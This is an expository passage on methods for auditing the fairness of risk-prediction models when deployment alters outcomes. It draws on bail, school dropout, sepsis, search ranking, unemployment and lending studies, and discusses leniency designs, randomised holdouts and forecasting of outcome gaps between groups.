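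The choice of metric had a larger effect. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull report in their longer working paper (2020) that, among defendants with the same recommendation, misconduct tends to be higher for Black defendants. An auditor who compared predictive values might conclude that the model was lenient towards them. Both findings can hold because the estimated average risks differ by race, and Arnold and colleagues stress that those risks may reflect discrimination, such as heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the broader problem of how much selectively observed outcomes can show about the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any algorithm could achieve.

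The design can also work when treatment changes outcomes instead of hiding them. Among flagged patients in the two-group hospital, the event rate is 53.3% for doctors who treat 25% of them and 26.7% for doctors who treat 75%. Extending a straight line through these points to a doctor who treats nobody gives 66.7%, the true precision. The hospital would have to assign patients to doctors by rota, because otherwise the doctors who treat most often may have the sickest patients.

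### When judges differ in more than leniency

Many studies of judges assume monotonicity, meaning that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. The assumption fails if, for example, a generally lenient judge is harsh on drug offences. Kleinberg and colleagues found no band of predicted risk in which stricter judges released more people than lenient ones. This supports the assumption, but judges could still disagree about individuals within a band.

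Arnold and colleagues don't need monotonicity, but the curve they extend must have the right shape. In a simple model from their 2022 paper,

misconduct rate among released defendants = average risk − ½ × skill × (1 − release rate).

Skill here is the difference in risk between the last and first defendants a judge would release. Suppose the average risk is 40% and all judges have a skill of 0.4. A judge who releases 70% of defendants sees a misconduct rate of 34%, and one who releases 90% sees 38%. A line through these points correctly reaches 40% at full release. But if the more lenient judge has a skill of 0.8, her rate is 36% and the line reaches only 37%. A quadratic curve can correct this if skill changes steadily with leniency and there are enough judges to fit it. If skill changed with leniency for defendants of only one race, a straight line would create a false difference in estimated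 risk between the races.

The design also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding on release. Arnold and colleagues consider this plausible because bail judges handle only that decision, though they can't test it fully. The assumption is harder to defend for doctors, because a doctor who prescribes a drug more often may also monitor patients better.

Small groups also limit this method. Arnold and colleagues left out 45,529 cases with defendants who were neither white nor Black. They also dropped 191,647 cases from court sessions or judges with too few cases or too little variety for the comparison. When they split the remaining data by charge or criminal record, the estimated release gap at equal risk ranged from 1.0 point for property offences to 10.7 points for violent offences, but the estimates were noisy for violent offences and felonies. An auditor of a single hospital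 would have far fewer decisions.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Under a strict cutoff, the scores of treated and untreated patients don't overlap, but patients just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a score of at least 50% and nobody else. If 49% of group A's patients with a score of 49% have the event, but 60% of group B's do, the model underestimates group B's risk at that score. It probably also underestimates group B's risk at 51%, although the hospital treats all of those patients and so can't observe their untreated outcomes.

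A regression discontinuity design uses this similarity to measure the effect of crossing the cutoff. The researcher fits one line or curve to outcomes below the cutoff and another to outcomes above it, then measures the jump between them at the cutoff. If the event rate is 50% for people just below and 30% for people just above, crossing the cutoff lowers the rate by 20 percentage points. This assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody can adjust a score to move a person across it.

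A regression discontinuity design lets an auditor study a system without systematic records of the help people received, as with Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran DEWS from 2012 to 2023 and used over 40 features to score pupils in grades 6 to 9. The state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. An auditor can't use the weighting estimators because nobody knows which pupils went untreated. A regression discontinuity design needs only scores and graduation records because it treats the warning itself as the treatment.

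Perdomo's doctoral thesis, *Performative Prediction: Theory and Practice* (2023), includes such a study, done with Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe on over a decade of DEWS data. The study compares pupils on either side of a cutoff between risk categories. The predictions were highly accurate, but the study found no evidence that they had improved graduation rates.

The thesis attributes this combination mainly to differences between schools. Within a school, a pupil's chance of graduating on time was almost unrelated to their individual performance. Most of the variation was between schools with different resources and wealth, and the model's features captured those differences. DEWS could therefore predict well by identifying the schools where many pupils would drop out, but a warning about one pupil did not change the conditions at their school.

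If the DEWS warnings changed no outcomes, they did not distort the error rates that a fairness auditor observes. Those rates may still differ from what they would be if pupils received no help at all, because teachers also support struggling pupils without a warning. The auditor would also need to repeat the analysis within each group, because warnings that helped one group and discouraged another could show no effect on average.

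The result is also limited to pupils near a cutoff. Teachers might use the warnings mainly for pupils at the highest risk, whose outcomes contribute little to the estimate of the jump between two categories. If teachers responded to the score and ignored the category, pupils just above and below a cutoff would get almost the same help, so there would be no jump even if the scores were useful.

Looking only near a cutoff also leaves little data for small groups. Suppose a group has 1,000 pupils, with 25 just below the cutoff and 25 just above. If about half of them graduate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in graduation rates is roughly 28 percentage points either way. Widening the range brings in more pupils, but they are less alike, and the result depends more on the fitted curves.

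### When every judge sees the same score

A shared score can remove the differences between judges that leniency designs need, but it doesn't always. New York's judges received a release recommendation based on the same six-item checklist, yet Kleinberg and colleagues found that the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer defendants than the most lenient fifth.

The design is less reliable if judges agree on the highest scores. Suppose every judge detains the 15% of group A with scores above 80%, and judges disagree only about lower scores. The strictest judge releases 65% of the group, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. The most lenient judge releases 85%, including an additional 20% of the group whose risk is 50%, so the misconduct rate rises to 27%. Extending a straight line through these two rates to a release rate of 100% gives an average risk of about 32% for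 the whole group. If the defendants whom everyone detains have a true risk of 85%, the correct average is 36%. If the score is badly wrong and their true risk is 40%, the correct average is 29%. The line gives 32% in both cases, so we can't use it to check whether the high scores are right.

If only 5% of group B scored above 80%, the unknown outcomes of those defendants could shift the group's average risk by at most 5 points, compared with 15 points in group A.

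*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes when experts consistently make the same decision. This can help a model learn from the experts if their agreement reflects real knowledge. But if judges agree because they all follow the score, using this method to audit the score would be circular. The auditor would record detained defendants as dangerous because the model had given them high scores, and the model would then appear accurate.

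Records from before the court adopted the score avoid this circularity, if risks have stayed the same. A court could also restore some variation by randomly withholding the score from judges in some cases. Without either option, an auditor can draw conclusions only about defendants close to the cutoff.

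## Randomised experiments on scores and decisions

An organisation can create the variation an auditor needs by randomising whether staff see a score, which cases near the threshold get a flag, who gets the treatment, or which sites use the system at a given time. Each of these experiments estimates a different effect.

| Randomised element | What the comparison estimates | What it repairs | What it leaves |
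|---|---|---|---|
| Whether staff see the score | The effect of showing the score; the model's metrics against outcomes without the model | Unmeasured confounding, lack of overlap, unrecorded responses to a flag | Treatment that staff give anyway; interference |
| The flag for cases near the threshold | The effect of a flag on those cases | Lack of overlap near the threshold | Cases far from the threshold |
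| The treatment | Untreated outcomes and the treatment's effect | Unmeasured confounding, lack of overlap | Unrecorded responses to a flag; interference |
| Whole sites or periods | The effect of the whole decision system | Interference within a site | Interference between sites; few units to compare |

Suppose the two-group hospital runs its model on everyone but hides the alerts for a random half of patients. Clinicians treat nobody without an alert, so everyone in the hidden half goes untreated, and recorded sensitivity there is 80% in both groups. The auditor doesn't have to model the clinicians' behaviour, and the method works even if they treat every patient whose alert they see. The experiment also measures the benefit of visible alerts, which prevent 96 events per 1,000 patients in group A and 32 in group B.

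If doctors already treated some patients before the model arrived, the half of patients whose scores are hidden shows outcomes without the model, not outcomes without treatment. In the earlier example, sensitivity measured in that half would be 70.6% in group A and 80% in group B. To observe untreated outcomes, the hospital would have to randomise the treatment, which is hard to justify if doctors already know it works.

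Randomising only near the threshold is less drastic. A hospital could flag a random half of patients with scores between 45% and 55%, then check calibration in that band for each group. Unlike a regression discontinuity design, this doesn't depend on fitted curves. But the experiment can't measure sensitivity, which depends on all flagged patients, including those with a score of 90%.

Randomising individual patients doesn't prevent interference, since patients with visible alerts may take intensive care beds from patients with hidden ones. It also misses slow changes in the population, as people who avoid the hospital because of its scores are absent from both halves of the experiment.

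*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists further biases for a model that predicts readmission. For example, hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model had classified as high-risk. Randomising follow-up appointments wouldn't remove this bias, because the score would still influence the readmission decision.

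An experiment that randomises whole wards accounts for competition for staff and beds within each ward. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) used a stepped-wedge design, which introduces a system at different sites in random order. They divided 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals into nine sets of five and switched on a sepsis alert in one more set every two months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the wards had 60,000 adult patients, and the alert went to a patient's nurse and doctor if at least two of three simple warning signs were present.

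Before a ward's turn came, the alert ran silently in its medical records. This is useful for an audit because the system records flags that staff can't respond to. The analysis has to compare wards with and without visible alerts in the same period, since care also changes over time, and this trial ran through the first waves of COVID-19. The comparison also includes only 45 wards.

### The Dane County trial

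Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by randomly hiding it from judges in some cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions. The PSA gives arrested people separate 1-to-6 scores for their risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can either release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return, or require cash bail.

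A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the PSA only if the number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people, using only the first hearing for each. Their counts give the following rates of signature bonds:

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 79.0% | 91.8% | 154 |
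| White women | 79.1% | 79.4% | 246 |
| Non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% | 734 |
| White men | 75.9% | 73.4% | 757 |
| Everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% | 1,891 |

Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what people did afterwards. They report suggestive evidence that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, widening an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. In the raw counts, the leniency towards women comes almost entirely from non-white women. There were too few non-white women for a separate analysis, and the largest of four differences is the most likely to be partly due to chance.

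The finding about high-risk men is also weaker because the researchers had to identify these men by estimating how people would behave under bail decisions they didn't get. The trial randomised the PSA but not bail, so this step assumes no unmeasured confounding. Judges also read a police account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, and the data include none of this information.

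*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which gives the final results, reports that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge didn't. But 28% of people were involved in new criminal activity with the PSA and 27% without it, and there were no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

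Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County. The other is that bail had little influence on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that estimate is right, bail changed few of the outcomes an audit would use, and treatment confounding would be small unless the people affected belonged mostly to one group.

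### Comparing the judge, the algorithm and both together

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the interim data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and a system that follows the PSA automatically. It measures errors in the bail decision, not in the score. A false negative is a person who gets a signature bond and then misbehaves, and a false positive is a person who gets cash bail but would have behaved well on a signature bond.

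False positives are not on record, but the trial still shows how the PSA changes them. Because of the randomisation, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond is the same with and without the PSA, apart from chance. Each of them is either a true negative, who gets the signature bond, or a false positive. Therefore, as shares of all cases,

false positives with PSA − false positives without = true negatives without − true negatives with.

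For missed court dates, the trial had 487 true negatives in 943 cases (51.6%) without the PSA and 484 in 948 (51.1%) with it. The PSA therefore raised false positives by about 0.6 percentage points, although the number without the PSA is unknown. False negatives rose from 23.1% to 23.3%, so total errors rose by about 0.8 points, well within what chance could produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for each case's features and also find no significant change in errors.

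An auditor can use this method within each racial group to see whether the PSA helped, but not to check whether the groups have equal false negative rates. The denominator of that rate is the number of people who would misbehave on a signature bond, which remains unknown.

The trial had no arm in which the court followed the PSA automatically, so the data give only a range for the difference between that system's error rate and the judge's. The person's behaviour is on record if the PSA recommends cash bail and the judge grants a signature bond, but not if the judge sets cash bail against the PSA's recommendation. The judge did so in 9.4% of cases without the PSA and 7.4% with it. In each such case, either the judge or the PSA is wrong, but the data don't show which. Moving an error from one to the other changes the difference between their error counts by two, so the range can be up to about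 15 percentage points wide.

The ranges were still informative, because the PSA's recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions. Following them automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. Among white people and among women, the increase was not statistically significant for missed court dates or new crimes. For missed court dates, the judge alone was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond. The method works for any algorithm that can make a recommendation from the same records. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

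Both analyses assume no interference between cases. Restricting the data to first arrests prevents one person from appearing in both arms, but the same judge still heard cases in both. A judge who learned from the printouts which facts the PSA counts could apply that knowledge in cases without a printout, and the trial would then understate the PSA's effect. The method also assumes that the PSA affected behaviour only through the judge's decision. Griffin and colleagues note that prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the PSA, so some defendants may have learned their scores.

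### How much an alert changes treatment

A hospital trial can measure how much an alert changes the propensity for treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that in a trial of a machine learning alert in a Thai hospital, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60.1% without it. If antibiotics within an hour lowered the risk of death by 10 percentage points, the 8.3-point increase in treatment would lower the observed death rate by about 0.8 points. The alert would therefore distort an audit only slightly. The prompt treatment that 60% of patients received without the alert would distort it more, and hiding the alert doesn't remove that distortion.

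For a fairness audit, a trial has to report this shift separately for each group, because an average of 8 points could be 12 in one group and 4 in another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared groups and found that the model's performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major deviation by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Because the study didn't randomise anything, this comparison can't show whether unequal treatment affected the results.

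A trial tests a model together with the response to its alerts. In another trial in the review, with 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, but the effects of the flag and the message can't be separated. The SEPTIC trial, listed in Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, can separate the effects of its two alerts because it randomises alerts to nurses and alerts to prescribing clinicians independently, which creates four groups among 25,668 patients.

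### Measuring a platform from outside

All these trials needed the organisation's cooperation. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) experimented on Google and Bing without the companies' cooperation, using a browser extension that rearranges search results on the user's computer. For each search, the extension randomly leaves the page alone, swaps certain results, or hides advertisements and shopping boxes. It takes about 40 milliseconds and doesn't store what people search for.

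Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. When Google's top result moved down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. In searches where Google showed a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

These figures are relevant to the European Commission's competition case against Google. In 2017, the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The experiment measures performative power, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' term for how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

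Clicks were also poor evidence that a ranking is right. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so click data would seem to confirm almost any of these rankings. Google's original order did reflect relevance to some extent, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there.

The experiment assumes that changing one page doesn't affect a person's later searches, so the researchers kept the changes too small to notice. The Commission's investigation had included a Bing experiment that stopped after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The researchers' 85 participants were people they knew or contacted directly, and were too few for a reliable comparison between groups. The approach also works only where the user's device displays the algorithm's output, so a patient couldn't use it to hide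 a sepsis score from a doctor.

### Withholding a tool that has become standard care

Ansari and colleagues point out that hiding a model's output for randomly chosen patients amounts to a perpetual trial. They object that once clinicians rely on the tool, hiding its output may put those patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get. Tracking overall outcomes avoids this problem but doesn't replace the trial, because if deaths don't fall, the model may be poor, staff may be ignoring it, or they may have no effective treatment to offer.

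The objection is weaker before a tool becomes standard care, when nobody knows whether it helps. In Dane County, hiding the PSA did no measurable harm. A staggered rollout suits this period because an organisation often can't train all its staff at once, and every site eventually gets the tool. Once they all have it, no site is left for comparison, so the design can't detect later deterioration. If the threshold is well chosen, randomising only near it limits the harm, because the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are closely balanced for those patients.

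A small permanent holdout, in which the hospital hides alerts for perhaps 5% of patients, allows continuous measurement. Whether it can be small enough depends on the precision the audit needs. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 75% in group B, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The number of patients with the event needed in each group is

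n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

If 20% of patients have the event without treatment, the holdout must include about 5,450 patients from each group. If the holdout is 5% of patients, each group must have about 109,000 patients in total. If only 2% have the event, both numbers are ten times as large.

Shrinking the holdout spreads the harm over a longer time but doesn't reduce the total, because the audit still needs the same number of patients without alerts. At the two-group hospital's treatment rates, hiding the alerts for 5,450 patients in each group would lead to about 520 avoidable events in group A and 160 in group B.

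The hospital can reduce this number by using data it already has. If the model affects care only through its alerts, the auditor can count missed events among all unflagged patients, not just those in the holdout. The auditor then needs the hidden alerts only to estimate precision, and multiplies that estimate by the total number of flagged patients to estimate how many events the model caught. If precision is 66.7% in both groups and the hospital hides 5% of alerts, about 13,300 patients per group are enough. The hospital would hide roughly 160 alerts in group A and 150 in group B, and about 64 events in group A and 20 in group B would occur that the alerts could have prevented.

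The experiment takes longer when a group is small. If group B makes up a tenth of admissions, the hospital needs about 133,000 admissions to reach 13,300 patients from that group. It could finish sooner by hiding a larger share of group B's alerts, but that would expose those patients to more of the risk to test whether the model is fair to them.

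## Projecting how deployment changes gaps between groups

A hospital can measure its model's counterfactual error rates in each group by hiding some alerts, but using a model that passes this audit can still create a gap in outcomes between the groups. In the two-group hospital, the predictor satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, but clinicians treat flagged patients more often in group A than in group B. As a result, the decision system prevents 96 events in group A and only 32 in group B, creating a gap of 64 events.

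Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, argue that a fairness audit should be about such gaps in outcomes. They want organisations to estimate, before deploying a model, how deployment would change a relevant inequality, such as the difference between women's and men's long-term unemployment. They accept that counterfactual metrics avoid the problem Mishler and Dalmasso found, in which treatment makes a fair model look unfair. But they object that these metrics still don't test whether a policy makes inequality worse.

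They illustrate this with an invented employment office that can train 40% of the unemployed. Caring for relatives or children raises a person's risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points, and 60% of women do such caring, compared with 20% of everyone else. Training lowers the risk by 20 points. When the office assigns training at random, 56% of women and 44% of everyone else become long-term unemployed. The office then builds a model to predict this risk. If it trains the people with the highest scores, roughly as the Flemish employment service would, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4. If it favours people with middling scores, as the Austrian service proposed, the gap grows to 17. Both policies use the same model, so any metric computed on the model alone is identical for both.

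The real Austrian model had an input for care duties that applied only to women and lowered their predicted chance of finding work. Such an input would move a woman up the queue for help under the Flemish policy, but could put her in the group that gets little support under the Austrian one.

### Forecasting a gap from earlier records

Zezulka and Genin prove that an auditor can forecast each group's event rate from records made before deployment. For each kind of person x and each possible decision d, the auditor multiplies three numbers and adds up the results:

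future event rate = Σ (share of the group who are x) × (share of them who will get d) × (event rate among such people who got d).

The first and last numbers come from the old records. The auditor has to work out the middle one, the new propensity, from the organisation's plan for using the scores. For example, if clinicians in the two-group hospital treated 75% of flagged patients in group B instead of 25%, the formula would give 104 events, the same as in group A, and the gap would close without any change to the model.

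The proof assumes consistency and no unmeasured confounding. It also assumes that deployment changes neither people's features nor the effect of each decision, and that the new policy gives each kind of person only decisions that some people of that kind received before. This last assumption requires more from the records than a counterfactual metric does. Suppose a hospital introduces a drug and a model together. Its old records show the untreated risk of every kind of patient, which is enough to estimate counterfactual sensitivity, but they can't show how many events the drug will prevent.

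### Swiss unemployment records

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, applied the method to people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons and simulated policies on half of them. Each person had entered one of six programmes or none. The outcome was a further 12 months of continuous unemployment, which happened to 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men.

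They used a doubly robust estimator to predict everyone's risk under all seven options. On average, vocational and computer courses cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, while job search programmes, by far the most common, raised it slightly. The simulated office then ranked people by a risk score and assigned them to programmes in order. The score was either unconstrained or adjusted towards demographic parity or equal opportunity between women and men. The office started either with the people at highest risk or with the middle 40%, and it gave each person either the most effective programme with a free place or a random one.

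The table shows long-term unemployment when the office started with the people at highest risk and chose the most effective programme.

| Places | Risk score | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation in 2003 | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Same number | Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times as many | Unconstrained | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
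| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

The unconstrained score narrowed the gap because women had a higher average risk and so got more of the useful places. The equal opportunity constraint brought women's scores closer to men's, which moved some women back in the queue. With the existing number of places, the overall long-term unemployment rate is 38.6% with or without a constraint, so Zezulka and Genin's tables don't support their claim that the constraints hamper efforts to reduce it. Starting with the middle group gave the same overall rate and a gap of 3.4 points, so the simulation doesn't support the Austrian argument that helping people at the highest risk is inefficient.

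Whether the results count against equal opportunity depends on how one measures inequality. With the existing places, the constrained score lowered long-term unemployment by 2.7 points for women and 2.9 for men, while the unconstrained score lowered it by 3.2 points for women and 2.5 for men. Someone who thinks a programme should help both sexes equally might prefer the constrained score. Zezulka and Genin don't claim there is one correct measure.

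The programme effects are estimated from real records that include each caseworker's assessment of the client, which makes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more believable than in most such data. The study only simulates the response to the scores, assuming that caseworkers follow the ranking exactly and that job-seekers don't react to it. It gives no confidence intervals for the gaps, although some of the differences are below one point. It also uses the same estimates to choose a person's programme and to project the result, so a programme whose effect it overestimates will look like a good choice. The figures for five times as many places are the least certain, because they assume that a course works equally well when far more of its graduates compete for the same jobs.

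### Loans that lower credit scores

The concern that a fairness constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect goes back to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). In its main example, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. The example tracks how a bank's lending decisions change each group's average score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects a profit only on applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. In group A, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance and the other 60% have a 50% chance.

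| Share of group A that gets a loan | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in group A's average score | +7 | +8 | +3 | −2 |

With no fairness constraint, the bank lends to 20% of group A, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. In group B, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of both groups. If group A makes up only a tenth of applicants, the bank earns most by lending to 80% of each group, because it loses less on the extra loans in group A than it would by giving up profitable loans in group B. Group A's average score then falls by 2 points. Under equal opportunity, which here means lending to the same share of the people in each group who would repay, it falls by about 3.

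Liu and colleagues prove that maximising profit never lowers a group's average score if the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require, as it is here. Either fairness constraint can raise the average, lower it or leave it the same, and neither is always safer. The constraints are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. An auditor who wants to predict a constraint's effect therefore still has to know whether the model misjudges that group's ability to repay.

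The theory covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran simulations using 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 and the repayment rate for each score, but they had to assume how much a repayment or default would change a score. The simulations can show only that harm is possible in a realistic population.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below a chosen limit. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such algorithms estimate a new model's impact by reweighting past outcomes. They therefore need records of what happened to people after earlier decisions, which Liu and colleagues didn't have.

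### When people leave, learn or comply

People may also respond to the model itself. Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, study users who leave a service that predicts badly for them, and applicants who change their features to get a better decision. They prove that repeated retraining can converge to a stable model after one group has disappeared from the data.

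Applying a fairness correction in each round of retraining can stop the predictions from ever settling. In one example, a service makes a single prediction for everybody, but the right answer is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Whichever group the prediction suits better grows to 60% of users. To correct for this, the developer always gives the worse-served group 60% of the weight when retraining. If the prediction is 0.2 in one round, it suits group A better, so the developer gives group B more weight and the next prediction is −0.2. The prediction then alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

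Another common correction penalises differences between the groups' losses. This can also disrupt retraining, because the penalty can give the combined loss more than one low point. Jin and colleagues instead add the squares of the groups' losses, weighted by group size, so a group with a large loss counts for more. In the notation of the earlier convergence theorem, retraining then converges if

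ε(1 + β′/γ) < 1,

where β′ is a version of the smoothness β that grows with the strength of the penalty. The more strongly a developer enforces fairness, the less the data can react before the guarantee fails.

The experiments used artificial and real data, including credit records, but the researchers simulated how people reacted. The researchers measured fairness by the gaps between groups in prediction loss and in share of users, not by who gets a loan or benefits from it.

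*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) models an employer that announces how it will judge applicants and workers who decide in response whether to improve their skills. If the groups end up equally productive, calibration and equal error rates no longer conflict, because they conflict only when the groups' underlying rates differ.

Whether an employer can achieve this depends on how many things it can adjust. Somerstep and colleagues prove that it is impossible with one skill and one hiring threshold if one group starts with less skill or pays more for training, because closing the gap requires different thresholds for the two groups and equal error rates require the same one. With many skills, the employer can put extra weight on trainable skills to encourage one group to learn, and balance the error rates using skills that nobody can change.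 The employer must know in advance how workers will respond, and Somerstep and colleagues test the method only on simulated workers. Employers using it would also still judge the same interview results differently depending on an applicant's group, which may be illegal.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the organisation change what a decision is worth. People choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, and a noisy test then decides whether they get a favourable decision. A person complies if

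cost of complying ≤ stakes × (chance of a favourable decision if compliant − chance if not).

Suppose those chances are 75% and 25% in both groups. Without any extra reward, half of group A would comply, but only 16% of group B would, because its costs of complying are higher. If a favourable decision adds no reward in group A but adds 2 units in group B, half of each group complies. Error rates and predictive values then match across the groups, even though the same decision brings them different rewards.

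Equal stakes can sometimes achieve the same result. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, a common reward raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, the only common stakes that equalise the groups punish compliance, which falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no data on how people respond. Penn and Patty say their model suits behaviour such as paying taxes but not fixed facts such as a medical diagnosis, so it can't describe the two-group hospital.

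### Tracing a gap to its cause

Defenders of predictor-level metrics can reply that a gap in outcomes doesn't show what went wrong. In the two-group hospital,

events prevented = patients at risk × sensitivity × share of flagged patients treated × success rate of treatment.

For group A, this is 200 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 96. Group B's figure of 32 could have at least three explanations:

| Explanation for group B | Sensitivity | Flagged patients treated | Success rate | Events prevented |
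|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians treat fewer patients | 80% | 25% | 80% | 32 |
| The treatment works less well | 80% | 75% | 26.7% | 32 |
| The model misses more patients | 26.7% | 75% | 80% | 32 |

An audit of outcomes gives the same result in all three cases, but only the last is a fault in the model. Replacing the model would not help patients who can't get to the hospital, or whose ward has too few nurses. Counterfactual sensitivity identifies the faulty model, which is a good reason to keep measuring it even if one agrees with Zezulka and Genin about the aim. It can't show that the whole system is working, because it is equally good in the first two rows, where the problem lies outside the model.

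The two audits therefore support different complaints. A developer can reasonably be held responsible for its model's counterfactual error rates and calibration in each group, among the kind of patients it sold the model for, but it usually doesn't control how often a hospital treats the patients the model flags. The hospital, as the deployer, can be held responsible for treatment rates, staffing and any threshold it sets. The division is less clear if the developer also recommends what to do with each score, since that recommendation is part of the policy. An employment service that builds its own model is responsible for both the model and how it is used.

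Zezulka and Genin describe forecasting a policy's effects as part of due diligence, and cite legal research that finds EU non-discrimination law moving towards a test of whether an algorithm worsens an existing inequality. A forecast can show that a deployer should have expected a gap to widen, or that the deployer never checked, but not that the system caused the gap to widen. Zezulka and Genin therefore also recommend designing a policy so that it can be evaluated later, for example by building in some randomisation.

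A deployer also shouldn't get credit for closing a gap by making one group worse off. The two-group hospital could eliminate its gap by treating only 25% of flagged patients in group A. Both groups would then have 168 events, and group A would have 64 more than it has now. An audit would show this harm if it reported each group's change in outcomes as well as the gap.
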